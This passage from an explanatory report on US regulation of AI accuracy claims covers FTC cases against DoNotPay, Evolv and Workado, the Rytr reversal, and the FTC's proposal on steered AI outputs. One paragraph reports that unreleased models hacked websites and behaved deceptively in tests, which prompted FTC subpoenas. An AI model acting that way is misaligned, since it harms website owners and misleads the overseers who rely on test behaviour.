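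Two advocacy groups wanted independent testing of the detector. One was the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), which commended the case. The other, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also wanted Workado to publish the detector's accuracy and tell customers that they could cancel. The FTC turned down all of these requests, replying that evidence could include independent testing but that a ban on unsupported claims already addressed the conduct in the complaint.

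### From investigation to final order

An FTC case usually begins in private. Staff gather documents and testimony, often through a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. If they conclude that the company has broken the law, they draft a complaint and may offer to settle. Workado signed its settlement before the commissioners voted on the case.

The commissioners then decide whether they have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, a much lower standard than proof. If they accept the settlement, they publish the complaint and a proposed consent order, a binding agreement that companies usually sign without admitting wrongdoing. The public has 30 days to comment, and the commissioners vote again on whether to make the order final. They approved Workado's order 3-0 both times, according to the FTC. If a company refuses to settle, the agency can try the case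 before an administrative law judge.

The FTC can instead sue in federal court, where there is no public comment period. It sued Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, and the two sides asked the judge to sign an agreed order. The result was the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

Both kinds of order matter mainly because they expose the company to fines for later violations. A company that deceives customers for the first time usually faces no fine under Section 5 of the FTC Act, but once a consent order is final, each violation of it can bring a fine of up to $53,088, the maximum the agency cited in 2025.

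### Robot lawyers, weapons scanners and other products

In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Two were about AI tools (DoNotPay's legal service and Rytr's writing assistant), and three were about schemes that promised buyers an income. The table compares the main cases about what a product could do. The third column gives the FTC's allegations, which the companies settled without a trial.

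| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Detects AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy | 74.5 percent at best on non-academic text | Ban on unsupported claims, customer notice, no payment |
| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | No testing against a human lawyer, and no lawyers hired to check the output | $193,000, customer notice, ban on unsupported claims |
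| Evolv | Scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Missed weapons, and up to 50 percent false alarms at a higher setting | Ban on misrepresentations, some schools may cancel contracts, no payment |
| IntelliVision | Facial recognition with top accuracy and "zero gender or racial bias" | No adequate evidence for either claim | Ban on unsupported claims, no payment |
| accessiBe | A plug-in makes any website meet accessibility guidelines | It did not do so for all websites | $1 million, ban on unsupported claims |
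| Air AI | Conversational AI can replace staff, and buyers will earn substantial income | Unsupported performance and earnings claims, false refund guarantees | Ban on selling business opportunities, $18 million judgment |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | "Active Listening" targets advertisements using overheard conversations | The service used no voice data | $930,000 in total, ban on misrepresentations |

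#### DoNotPay

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a chatbot that it advertised as able to "sue anyone at the press of a button". The FTC examined the service feature by feature. When an assault victim chose "Sue Now" and entered a short phrase about the incident, the software produced a half-page letter demanding money. The chatbot answered any further questions or concerns with the same irrelevant reply about account settings. DoNotPay also claimed that another feature could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but it could not.

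The company had not tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer, and no lawyers checked the quality of its documents. Its website displayed praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young writers. In January 2022 its chief executive promised the State Bar of California to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer". The company kept using it, including after a second assurance in June 2023.

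The final order, which the FTC announced in early 2025, also required DoNotPay to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order covers claims about any professional service, so the company would need evidence to advertise an AI accountant too. EPIC had asked the FTC to require disclaimers about errors, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked for audits. In letters to the commenters, the FTC (2025) declined both requests and relied on the rule that DoNotPay must have evidence before it makes a claim.

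In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, supported the DoNotPay case but wrote that the FTC had no power to regulate AI as such. He also doubted that the public would benefit from aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly against a tool that worked, or one whose maker honestly advertised it as doing less. He objected to the claims, and a more modest advertisement for the same software might have been lawful.

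#### Evolv

Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states, according to the FTC, and school systems made up half of its business. The company claimed that the scanners found all weapons, ignored ordinary belongings and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent.

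Evolv's two main promises, to detect weapons and to ignore harmless items, conflict. A scanner sensitive enough to catch small knives will also flag more laptops and water bottles, and reducing those false alarms means missing more knives. If half of all harmless entrants set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would need staff to check about 500 of them every morning. Evolv might have been able to support either claim at some setting, but a school needs both to be true at the same setting.

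The FTC also objected to how Evolv described its evidence. The company advertised a report from a sports security center as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to the FTC, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences.

#### The other companies

Like Workado, IntelliVision combined a performance claim with an impressive account of its training data. It said it had trained its facial recognition software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the images showed about 100,000 people, and that IntelliVision had used software to create variants of those images. Such variants can help a system cope with changes in lighting or angle, but they add no new people, so they do little to support a claim of equal accuracy across sexes and races.

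The accessiBe case was more straightforward because the company's claim referred to a published standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which set out how to make web pages usable by people with disabilities. Anyone can check a website against these guidelines, but there is no equivalent standard for checking whether a product "works like a lawyer."

The "Active Listening" case involved AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated statements about the use or abilities of AI. Cox Media Group and its partners told business customers that they could place local advertisements based on conversations picked up by people's smart devices. According to DiResta, the FTC alleged that they were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The FTC (2026) finalized the orders in August, with Cox paying $880,000 and each partner $25,000. The case did not require an accuracy test because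 the advertised technology was not in use.

Air AI falls between these cases and the income schemes. It sold conversational software as a replacement for human staff, but the FTC's case also covered claims about earnings and refunds. The FBA Machine case was almost entirely about income. Its owner guaranteed earnings from online shops run with AI-powered software, and the FTC put consumers' losses at more than $15 million. Growth Cave, which sold online business programs, was a similar case. Buyers in these schemes had little reason to care about the software's accuracy if it never earned them the promised money.

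### Why some orders carry no money

For many years the FTC used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to get refunds for deceived customers. That section lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and the FTC argued that a court could also order repayment. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, holding that the word "injunction" does not cover repayment and that the section applies only where a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

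The agency can still seek refunds under Section 19, but this is slower in an ordinary deception case. The FTC must first obtain a final administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can go directly to court if the company broke one of the agency's trade rules. Such rules exist for business opportunities and telemarketing, but none covers accuracy percentages.

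This partly explains why the largest sums in these cases come from income schemes. The proposed FBA Machine settlement carries a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because of the defendants' limited ability to pay. Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv paid nothing. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay, accessiBe and Cox Media Group did, but the FTC has less leverage to obtain such payments after *AMG*.

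The FTC had to work around the ruling in its case against Evolv. It wanted to let schools cancel multiyear contracts they had signed with the company between April 2022 and June 2023. All five commissioners approved the case, but Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected to this remedy, arguing that it amounted to rescission, the undoing of a contract, which is available only under Section 19 (Holyoak, 2024).

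Ferguson (2024) disagreed in the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* on Evolv, although he thought the remedy was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. He argued that rescission both ends future obligations and restores each side to its position before the contract, which would have meant returning the schools' money. The Evolv order only stops the company from collecting future payments under contracts it won by deception. He also argued that the violation was ongoing because Evolv was still holding schools to those contracts.

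Ferguson's distinction is reasonable, but it has odd results for schools. A school that had paid for its whole contract in advance would get nothing back, while a school with three years of payments left could avoid them all. The remedy also favors sellers that collect their money early.

### The Rytr reversal

Rytr sells a writing assistant that drafts emails and articles. It also drafted customer reviews until the FTC intervened. In its 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the review feature gave users the means to deceive others, and that offering it was an unfair practice because it could produce numerous reviews without regard for accuracy. The FTC did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what its software could do. Rytr settled in December 2024 and accepted a ban on offering any review-writing service. Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak dissented.

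In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and to change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the agency voted 2-0 to set the Rytr order aside, with Rytr's consent. The FTC had set aside an order on its own initiative only once or twice in the previous two decades, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

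The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rests on a legal argument as well as the new policy. In the agency's reading, a company that supplies others with the means to deceive can be liable in at least three situations:

- it gives sellers deceptive marketing material,
- its product is inherently deceptive,
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

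The commissioners found that the complaint fitted none of them. Rytr had written no marketing material for anyone. Its tool had an honest use, since a real customer could edit the draft into a genuine review. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them, or that Rytr knew of any unlawful use. The commissioners also rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint gave no evidence that substantial harm to consumers was likely or that it outweighed the benefits. Ferguson had written in his dissent that the theory would make the makers of pencils, printers and word processors equally liable.

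The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* called the decision "a green light for scammers". Ben Winters, the group's director of AI and privacy, argued that it signals to people that fake reviews are acceptable if a technology company produces them with AI. His argument goes too far, because publishing a fake review is still illegal. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that the FTC sent warning letters about fake reviews on the same day as the decision.

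The critics have a stronger argument about what Rytr had reason to know. Few people have honest first-hand experience of a thousand products, and Rytr, unlike a pencil maker, kept a record of what each customer wrote. The FTC should have stated in its 2024 complaint where those reviews went, and that omission is a good reason to doubt the original order. But the agency could also have investigated before abandoning the case. Its reasoning leaves it free to bring a similar case with better facts, though the Action Plan makes that less likely for now.

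The FTC now distinguishes between what a company says about its tool and what other people might do with it. The agency still targets false claims about a tool's abilities, and the order cites DoNotPay as an example of the cases the agency will continue to bring. A company that sells a tool with lawful uses is generally not responsible for a customer's misuse unless the company knew or had reason to know about it.

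A product can raise questions about both the company's claims and how customers might misuse it. Workado advertised that a paid version of its detector could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". That claim would be false if the feature didn't work, and a student could also use the feature to cheat. In assessing that misuse under the Rytr reasoning, the FTC would have to consider that a marketer might use the same feature to make prose less robotic.

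Lawyers disagree about how far the FTC has retreated. The Mondaq article found that the agency appeared to have largely stopped bringing cases against AI companies over their products' capabilities. DiResta describes a narrower retreat, in which the FTC still pursues false statements about those capabilities. The Cox Media Group orders support DiResta, but they concern a service that simply did not do what its sellers described. Workado's case is the latest one here in which the FTC measured a working AI product against a specific accuracy claim. The company had stopped making that claim by June 2024.

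### The subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

None of these cases involved a leading AI developer. On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to two of these developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Accuracy is at most part of the inquiry, which followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

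CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed the subpoenas and that the investigation had begun in the summer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Anthropic, which was pitching its share offering to investors that day, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

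The testimony demands are the latest reported step in the investigation, which has not yet led to a complaint. The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to accuracy claims. FTC staff could compare the advertisements with the incident records to see whether either company overstated the safety or reliability of its products to customers. The FTC made the same kind of comparison in the Workado case, on a much smaller scale. The inquiry could equally end in a complaint about privacy or security, or in no case at all.

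### Small firms, settlements and a vague standard

Critics can fairly say that the FTC has mostly pursued minor companies, settled with them, and left other sellers unsure how much evidence they need for their claims.

The weakest part of this criticism is the claim that the FTC pursues small companies. Workado sold a $49 subscription built on a student project, but Evolv's scanners were in thousands of venues and Cox Media Group is a large broadcaster. Small sellers may also make cruder claims. OpenAI publishes footnotes about test settings with its scores, and it is harder to bring a deception charge over a score with published test conditions than over an unqualified claim of 98 percent accuracy. Still, far more people use the large developers' products, so a modest exaggeration by one of them could mislead many more buyers than Workado reached. The FTC has not yet obtained an order against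 any of those developers over an accuracy claim about its models.

Because these cases settled, other companies can learn less from them. A consent order binds only the company that signs it, and a judge who approves an agreed order does not decide whether the allegations are true. No court had to decide whether a test on academic abstracts can support a claim about marketing copy, or what "robot lawyer" means to a reasonable buyer. Workado might well have lost on the first question. DoNotPay had a better argument on the second, but it had also made so many specific promises about its documents that the slogan hardly mattered.

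Settling lets the FTC act faster, and a small company may not have the money or evidence for a trial. The agency finalized its order against Workado less than four months after proposing it.

The evidence standard is deliberately vague because one rule has to cover both a text detector and a weapons scanner. Workado's evidence must follow methods "generally accepted in the profession". That phrase works well for drugs, where researchers broadly agree on how to run a trial, but it gives less guidance to the seller of an AI detector because testing detectors is not a long-established profession. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* describes the standard for AI performance claims as still developing.

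The FTC required DoNotPay's evidence to be sufficient in quality and quantity, and its later Workado order also required the evidence to be timely. Other sellers can use the list of records that Workado must keep as a checklist. A company that followed it would have avoided Workado's mistake, but it still wouldn't know how many texts to test, how closely they must match customers' texts, or when a new model version requires a new test. The FTC could answer some of these questions in published guidance without waiting for a trial.

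#### Whether the cases deter anyone

The evidence on deterrence consists of anecdotes about individual companies. Techdirt noted with some scorn that DoNotPay had replaced "robot lawyer" with "AI consumer champion". The new slogan promises much less, so the FTC case may have restrained the company's marketing after its own assurances to the State Bar had failed to do so. Evolv's customers seem to have been less affected. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* summarises a news report that schools and stadiums remained satisfied with the scanners, though an affiliate of the outlet that published the report held Evolv shares. Customers may stay because they are happy with the product or because they have no easy replacement for it.

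The payments themselves seem too small to deter sellers. A DoNotPay subscription cost $36 every two months, or $216 a year, so the $193,000 that the company paid equals a year's fees from about 900 subscribers. A seller that expects to gain more than that from a false claim, and thinks the FTC probably won't notice, has little financial reason to test its product first. Legal fees and bad publicity do further damage, and a company already under an order has much more to lose from a second offence, but a competitor that has never dealt with the agency doesn't face that added risk.

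Researchers could fairly easily test whether the FTC's case against Workado, announced in April 2025, affected other AI-detector companies. They could use archived web pages to compare what those companies claimed before and after the announcement. If many of them removed their accuracy percentages or began to describe their tests, while sellers of unrelated AI tools did not, the case probably influenced companies besides Workado, which signed the order.

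## Whether selling a helpful assistant promises accurate answers

Most people who use AI use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, and never see an accuracy figure like Workado's 98 percent. The makers describe these assistants as helpful, reliable or truth-seeking. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed in July 2026, would treat such descriptions as promises about how the companies design their products. Consumer groups, libertarians, a former FTC official and the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposal.

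A policy statement explains to companies how an agency intends to apply existing law, and creates no new duties. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a note by the law firm BCLP, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and calls it curious that the FTC asked for comments at all.

### The FTC's argument

The FTC starts from companies' marketing, quoting Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and OpenAI's statement that it is working to make AI "more useful and reliable". It concludes from such material that AI companies have told the public, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". A company that makes this claim has promised only that it is trying to provide a correct answer.

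The FTC then argues that consumers believe this. In a passage in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the agency writes that people reasonably expect AI systems to aim for "truthful and accurate outputs". According to a figure it cites as evidence of trust, users accept AI answers without further fact-checking more than 90 percent of the time. The agency accepts that a system also has to be brief, clear and relevant, and that balancing these aims with accuracy will often match what users expect.

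On this theory, a developer is likely to deceive consumers if it secretly steers its system away from what users asked for or would reasonably expect. In the FTC's best-known example, which is hypothetical, a developer trains its model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what it regards as "historical injustices" in the facts, but still advertises the model as accurate. The developer's reason doesn't matter, so steering to comply with a state law is as deceptive as steering out of political conviction. In a footnote, the FTC exempts refusals to produce content that the Constitution does not protect and limits imposed for cybersecurity.

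According to the FTC text that Compliance Alliance reposted as *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company can avoid liability by making clear to users that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The notice must be more prominent and persistent the further the product departs from what people expect, according to PPC Land's trade-press account of the proposal, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

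### Steering and ordinary error

The FTC distinguishes steering from hallucination. It explains in another footnote that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves" raise a problem under Section 5, because they come from the limits of the technology and not from a decision to pursue some other aim. A company can still deceive people about how often hallucinations happen, as DiResta noted in describing the agency's approach.

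Suppose a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose of a painkiller. If the model simply got the number wrong, the error alone breaks no rule that the FTC enforces. If the company advertised that its chatbot is never wrong about doses, the advertisement is deceptive. If the company trained the model to recommend higher doses because a drug maker paid for it, that is steering, and it would be deceptive even if the company's marketing never mentioned doses.

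The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), which filed the comment of the 21 attorneys general, cautioned against such a broad exemption for hallucinations because developers may eventually be able to reduce them through design. Developers can already do this to some extent by influencing how readily a model answers when it is unsure, which helps explain why Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience.

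If a developer trained its model to guess because customers like an assistant that always has an answer, the resulting errors would come partly from technical limits and partly from a commercial aim that users don't know about. It is hard to tell whether the FTC would call them hallucination or steering. Such errors probably affect far more people than secret political training does.

### The executive order and Colorado

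The proposal came from a dispute about state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to the FTC's announcement of the proposal, the order told the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The order named Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act.

Colorado's law targeted "algorithmic discrimination." The FTC argues that developers could respond to such a law by distorting accurate outputs so that results do not differ statistically between protected groups. Under the FTC's theory, a developer that did this without disclosing it would be deceiving its users, so the agency concludes that federal law overrides, or preempts, the state law wherever the two conflict. The FTC Act has no express preemption clause, so the argument depends on implied preemption, which a court can find when a company can't obey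 both laws or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

The law changed while this argument was developing. PPC Land reports that xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 and that the US Justice Department joined the case. A federal court then barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the act until Colorado had finished its regulations and the court had ruled. In May the legislature replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill gives people information and rights concerning automated decisions, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC wrote in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

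Comments closed on 31 July, and the proposal does not appear to have become final. In August the FTC released a related statement on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, an article by the advocacy group Free Press, treats the AI proposal as an early hint of that statement. The courts have not yet ruled on the preemption theory.

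### The case for the proposal

Users can rarely detect a hidden objective on their own. If a developer takes money from a mattress company and trains its chatbot to rank that company's mattresses first, each answer may still look sensible. A suspicious user could ask a second chatbot the same question, but would learn only that the two disagree.

Even opponents of the proposal accept that this could be deceptive. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, compare it to a search engine's failure to label paid results, which the FTC has long regarded as deceptive. A supporter can then ask why a political motive should make it any less deceptive. In both cases, the developer knew the user wanted an honest answer and deliberately supplied something else.

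People also seem to check AI answers very little. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls the proposal "an important step". It cites Pew Research Center research in which users clicked on the sources inside an AI search summary only 1 percent of the time, and a study in which people trusted systems more when they sounded confident, even when the confidence was unwarranted.

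FDD wants the FTC to go further and require companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on the state media of hostile governments. That would stretch the theory considerably. If a model repeats Russian state media because there is a lot of it online, the developer has not secretly steered the answer, so the problem looks more like error. FDD's other main suggestion is easier to defend. It wants developers that advertise accuracy to keep records of where their main data came from, and the FTC to treat those records as support for the claim. Workado already has to keep similar records about its test texts.

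### Slogans and expectations

Many of the quoted slogans are probably puffery. Sayyed objects in particular that the FTC has inferred a single industry-wide promise from different companies' marketing. He would require the agency to examine each company's statements separately, using surveys or copy tests where the meaning is unclear. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed what the major providers say about their products and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for enforcement.

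Some history supports the critics. As Szóka and colleagues point out, Encyclopaedia Britannica promised the "sum of human knowledge" in 1910, and the FTC later sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices but not over bias in their articles. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to investigate it without evaluating the news itself. When the conservative video producer PragerU sued YouTube for restricting its videos, an appeals court held in 2020 that YouTube's praise of free expression was opinion or puffery.

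One advantage of the FTC's theory over a case about Fox's slogan is that it concerns what the company is trying to do. A developer knows what it trains its models to produce. If it tells customers that the model is designed to give the most accurate answer, while instructing its staff to alter correct answers on some subject, it has misdescribed its own purpose. The FTC can already act against a seller for stating an opinion it does not honestly hold, and a false statement of purpose is similar. But the company must have stated a purpose itself. "Meet your thinking partner", another slogan the FTC quotes, contains hardly any claim, and xAI is not responsible for Anthropic's use of the word "accurate".

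#### The 90 percent figure

The evidence about consumers is weaker than the evidence about marketing. Szóka and colleagues traced the 90 percent figure to a Forbes article about a report by Anthropic, in which 8.7 percent of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. People may skip checking because they are busy or the question isn't important to them. A count based on conversations would also miss anyone who checked elsewhere.

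Sayyed adds that people's reliance on an answer reveals little about what they think the developer was aiming for. They might rely on a system even if they expect it to weigh accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The attorneys general go further and suggest that consumers may already expect companies to adjust their products to comply with anti-discrimination law. If so, the adjustments that worry the FTC most would not mislead consumers.

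The FTC could reply that it may sometimes presume what consumers believe when a seller leaves something out, but it would do better to test those beliefs. Researchers could show a random half of a group an ordinary description of a chatbot, and show the other half the same description with a sentence disclosing that the developer adjusts certain answers and why. If the disclosure surprised people and made them less willing to use the product, the FTC would have evidence that consumers expected otherwise and that the omission was material. Sayyed notes that the agency can also use its Section 6(b) powers to require companies to submit information for a study. That would be a reasonable first step, since he writes that the main support for the FTC's suspicion that companies are secretly distorting facts is a single news report about one employee's remarks.

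### What counts as accurate

Unlike a question about the boiling point of water, a request for advice about a marriage has no correct answer. Sayyed points out that the FTC itself lists relationships, personal development and spirituality among the uses of AI. A good system could give many defensible answers on these subjects, so the agency would have no "best output" against which to measure a distortion. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an article from the law firm ZwillGen, argues more generally that the FTC has misunderstood how developers build AI systems. Every model reflects developers' choices about data, training and instructions, so there is no unsteered version to compare it with.

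Several groups also reject the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) argues that bias causes inaccuracy, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* makes much the same point. The attorneys general cite a genetic risk tool that was less accurate for patients who were not white because its training data came from a large but racially uniform group.

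The two sides are partly describing different adjustments. Suppose a lender uses software to predict who will repay a loan. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay, and group B has 100, of whom 60 would.

- If the software learned mostly from group A, it might approve the right 80 people there but only 40 of the 60 good applicants in group B. It is wrong about 20 of the 200 applicants, so it is 90 percent accurate. Correcting its bias against group B raises accuracy to 100 percent.
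- If the software is already right about everyone, it approves 80 people in group A and 60 in group B. Making the approval rates equal, at 70 each, means rejecting 10 people who would repay and approving 10 who would not. Accuracy falls from 100 percent to 90.

Civil rights groups are thinking of the biased software, while the FTC is worried about equalised rates. Real cases are harder to classify, because nobody knows in advance who would repay, and past records may reflect earlier discrimination. The FTC would therefore have to show how a particular adjustment affected a particular product. It can't infer a loss of accuracy just because the company tried to reduce bias.

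Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to verifiable facts, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided the data it was supposed to avoid. The FTC would then have no authority over advice or contested historical judgments, but it could still pursue a company that made a definite, false claim about its system's design.

### Examples from one political direction

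The FTC's examples of improper aims include "equity", the correction of historical injustices, the avoidance of disparate impact and "left-wing ideology". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* accuses the agency of sensationalizing the idea that AI companies plan to indoctrinate their users with progressive views. Sayyed, who headed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, also objects to the choice of examples. He argues that a user whose request runs into an undisclosed safety limit is steered away from her goal just as much as one who gets an answer shaped by equity, and that the law of deception does not distinguish between the two cases based on their politics.

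The exemption for refusals may have a justification that isn't political. People can see a refusal and go elsewhere, but they usually can't tell when an answer is slanted. That would justify exempting open refusals of every kind, but not safety measures that quietly make an answer worse. It also doesn't explain the choice of examples. The FTC could largely fix that by adding an example of a developer that trains its chatbot to flatter its owner or to play down criticism of the government.

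### First Amendment limits

The First Amendment protects false statements in advertising much less than it protects political speech. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues that a chatbot's answers are mostly the developer's noncommercial speech, and that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". Szóka and colleagues rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a government may not change the mix of views in private speech to correct what it considers bias. However, *Moody* concerned social media feeds, and Justice Barrett wrote separately that AI might raise different questions. The ACLU (2026) treats some uses of AI as protected speech and others as unprotected.

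TechFreedom's own examples show that the FTC can sometimes separate an advertisement from the content it promotes. In 2020 a federal court in Maryland considered the FTC's case against Agora Financial, which sold a book about reversing diabetes. The court declined to evaluate the book's medical theories but found two misrepresentations in the advertising. The advertising promised that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of the book was about diet. It also promised that the method was "scientifically proven" to work in 28 days, although no one had tested it.

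An AI company's claims divide in a similar way. If a developer advertises that it gives its model no instructions about political parties, the FTC can check this by reading the instructions, without deciding which party is right. To disprove a claim that the model is "truth-seeking", the FTC would have to decide what is true on each disputed subject, so TechFreedom's objection applies fully.

#### Compelled disclosure

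The FTC's proposed remedy raises a separate First Amendment problem. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, but the Supreme Court refused in 2018 to extend that rule to contested subjects such as abortion. TechFreedom argues that whether a developer's choices prevent the best possible answer is a matter of opinion, and that the developer presumably made those choices because it thought they would improve the answers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation raise the same objection to compelled disclaimers from a different political position (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier*, 2026).

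The strength of the constitutional objection to a required notice depends heavily on its wording. "We adjust loan scores so that approval rates are similar across racial groups" is a factual description, though the policy behind it is controversial. "This product puts ideology ahead of accuracy" is the government's criticism of the policy, and a company forced to print it would have a strong constitutional case. Sayyed suggests that the FTC expressly accept any accurate, factual description of a system's aims and limits. That would answer most of the objection, although some judges might still consider a notice about race controversial.

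### Obeying the state and telling customers

The preemption claim is the weakest part of the proposal, because the FTC itself provides the answer to it. If a clear disclosure prevents deception, a company can adjust its system to comply with Colorado law and still comply with federal law by telling users about the change. Sayyed and the attorneys general agree that companies don't have to choose between the two laws, although Sayyed accepts much more of the FTC's general approach. Open Markets Institute's *FTC Should Protect Consumers. Not Shield AI Companies from State Oversight* also accuses the agency of inventing a conflict.

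The best argument for the FTC is that few companies would willingly put a prominent, permanent notice on their product telling customers that it sometimes departs from accuracy, so the state law would create a temptation to stay silent. But the company would still be choosing to deceive its customers. Sayyed argues that a court can't find a conflict merely because disclosure is burdensome.

The theory also does not fit Colorado's law well. The FTC infers what consumers expect largely from chatbot slogans, while the new Colorado act covers automated decisions about people. A bank that buys software to screen loan applicants probably expects the software to keep the bank within the law, and is unlikely to have the same expectations as someone who reads that Grok is truth-seeking.

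The FTC also cannot settle the matter by publishing its opinion. Courts decide whether federal law overrides a state's, and they give limited weight to an agency's view that has not gone through formal rulemaking. The FTC invited comments but did not follow the longer procedure Congress prescribed for binding rules on deceptive practices, which includes informal hearings and judicial review. If Colorado's law violates the Constitution, a court can strike it down without relying on the FTC Act. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a comment from the libertarian Cato Institute, agree with the FTC that some state AI laws threaten free speech, but they don't want a federal agency deciding what makes a model accurate either.

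### The proposal without preemption

Much of the proposal does not depend on preemption. Without it, AI products would still be subject to Section 5, a hallucination alone would not be a violation, and a disclosure would have to be prominent enough to correct what people had been told. Sayyed would replace the preemption passage with a simpler rule that complying with state law is no defense to a deceptive claim. An appeals court accepted a similar principle in *Spiegel v. FTC* (1976), holding that the FTC could find a violation even if the company's conduct was proper under Illinois law.

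Suppose a company advertises that its hiring software "ranks candidates on qualifications alone" but also adjusts the scores to meet a state's anti-discrimination rules. The advertisement is false whether or not the state required the adjustment. The company can correct it by changing one sentence, and the state doesn't have to change its law. The FTC could bring a case over this claim today, using the advertisement and the software's design documents, without claiming that every AI company has promised the best possible answer.

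## State attorneys general and sector regulators

Every US state has its own law against deceptive selling, and state officials can enforce it without waiting for the FTC. Texas's attorney general settled a case about an advertised hallucination rate in September 2024, a week before the FTC announced Operation AI Comply. Agencies that license a single industry can also threaten to take away a company's license, which would force it to stop selling. California's motor vehicle regulator made that threat against Tesla over the names of its driving software.

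### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rates

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' condition and treatment inside the electronic health record. It had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The Texas Attorney General said at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. The settlement describes the products as "meant to be relied on by physicians and other medical staff", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

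Pieces advertised on its website a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000 (Troutman Pepper, 2024). The two limits are equal, since 0.001 percent is 1 in 100,000. A hospital could not tell from the figures whether Pieces had measured two grades of error or stated one result in two ways.

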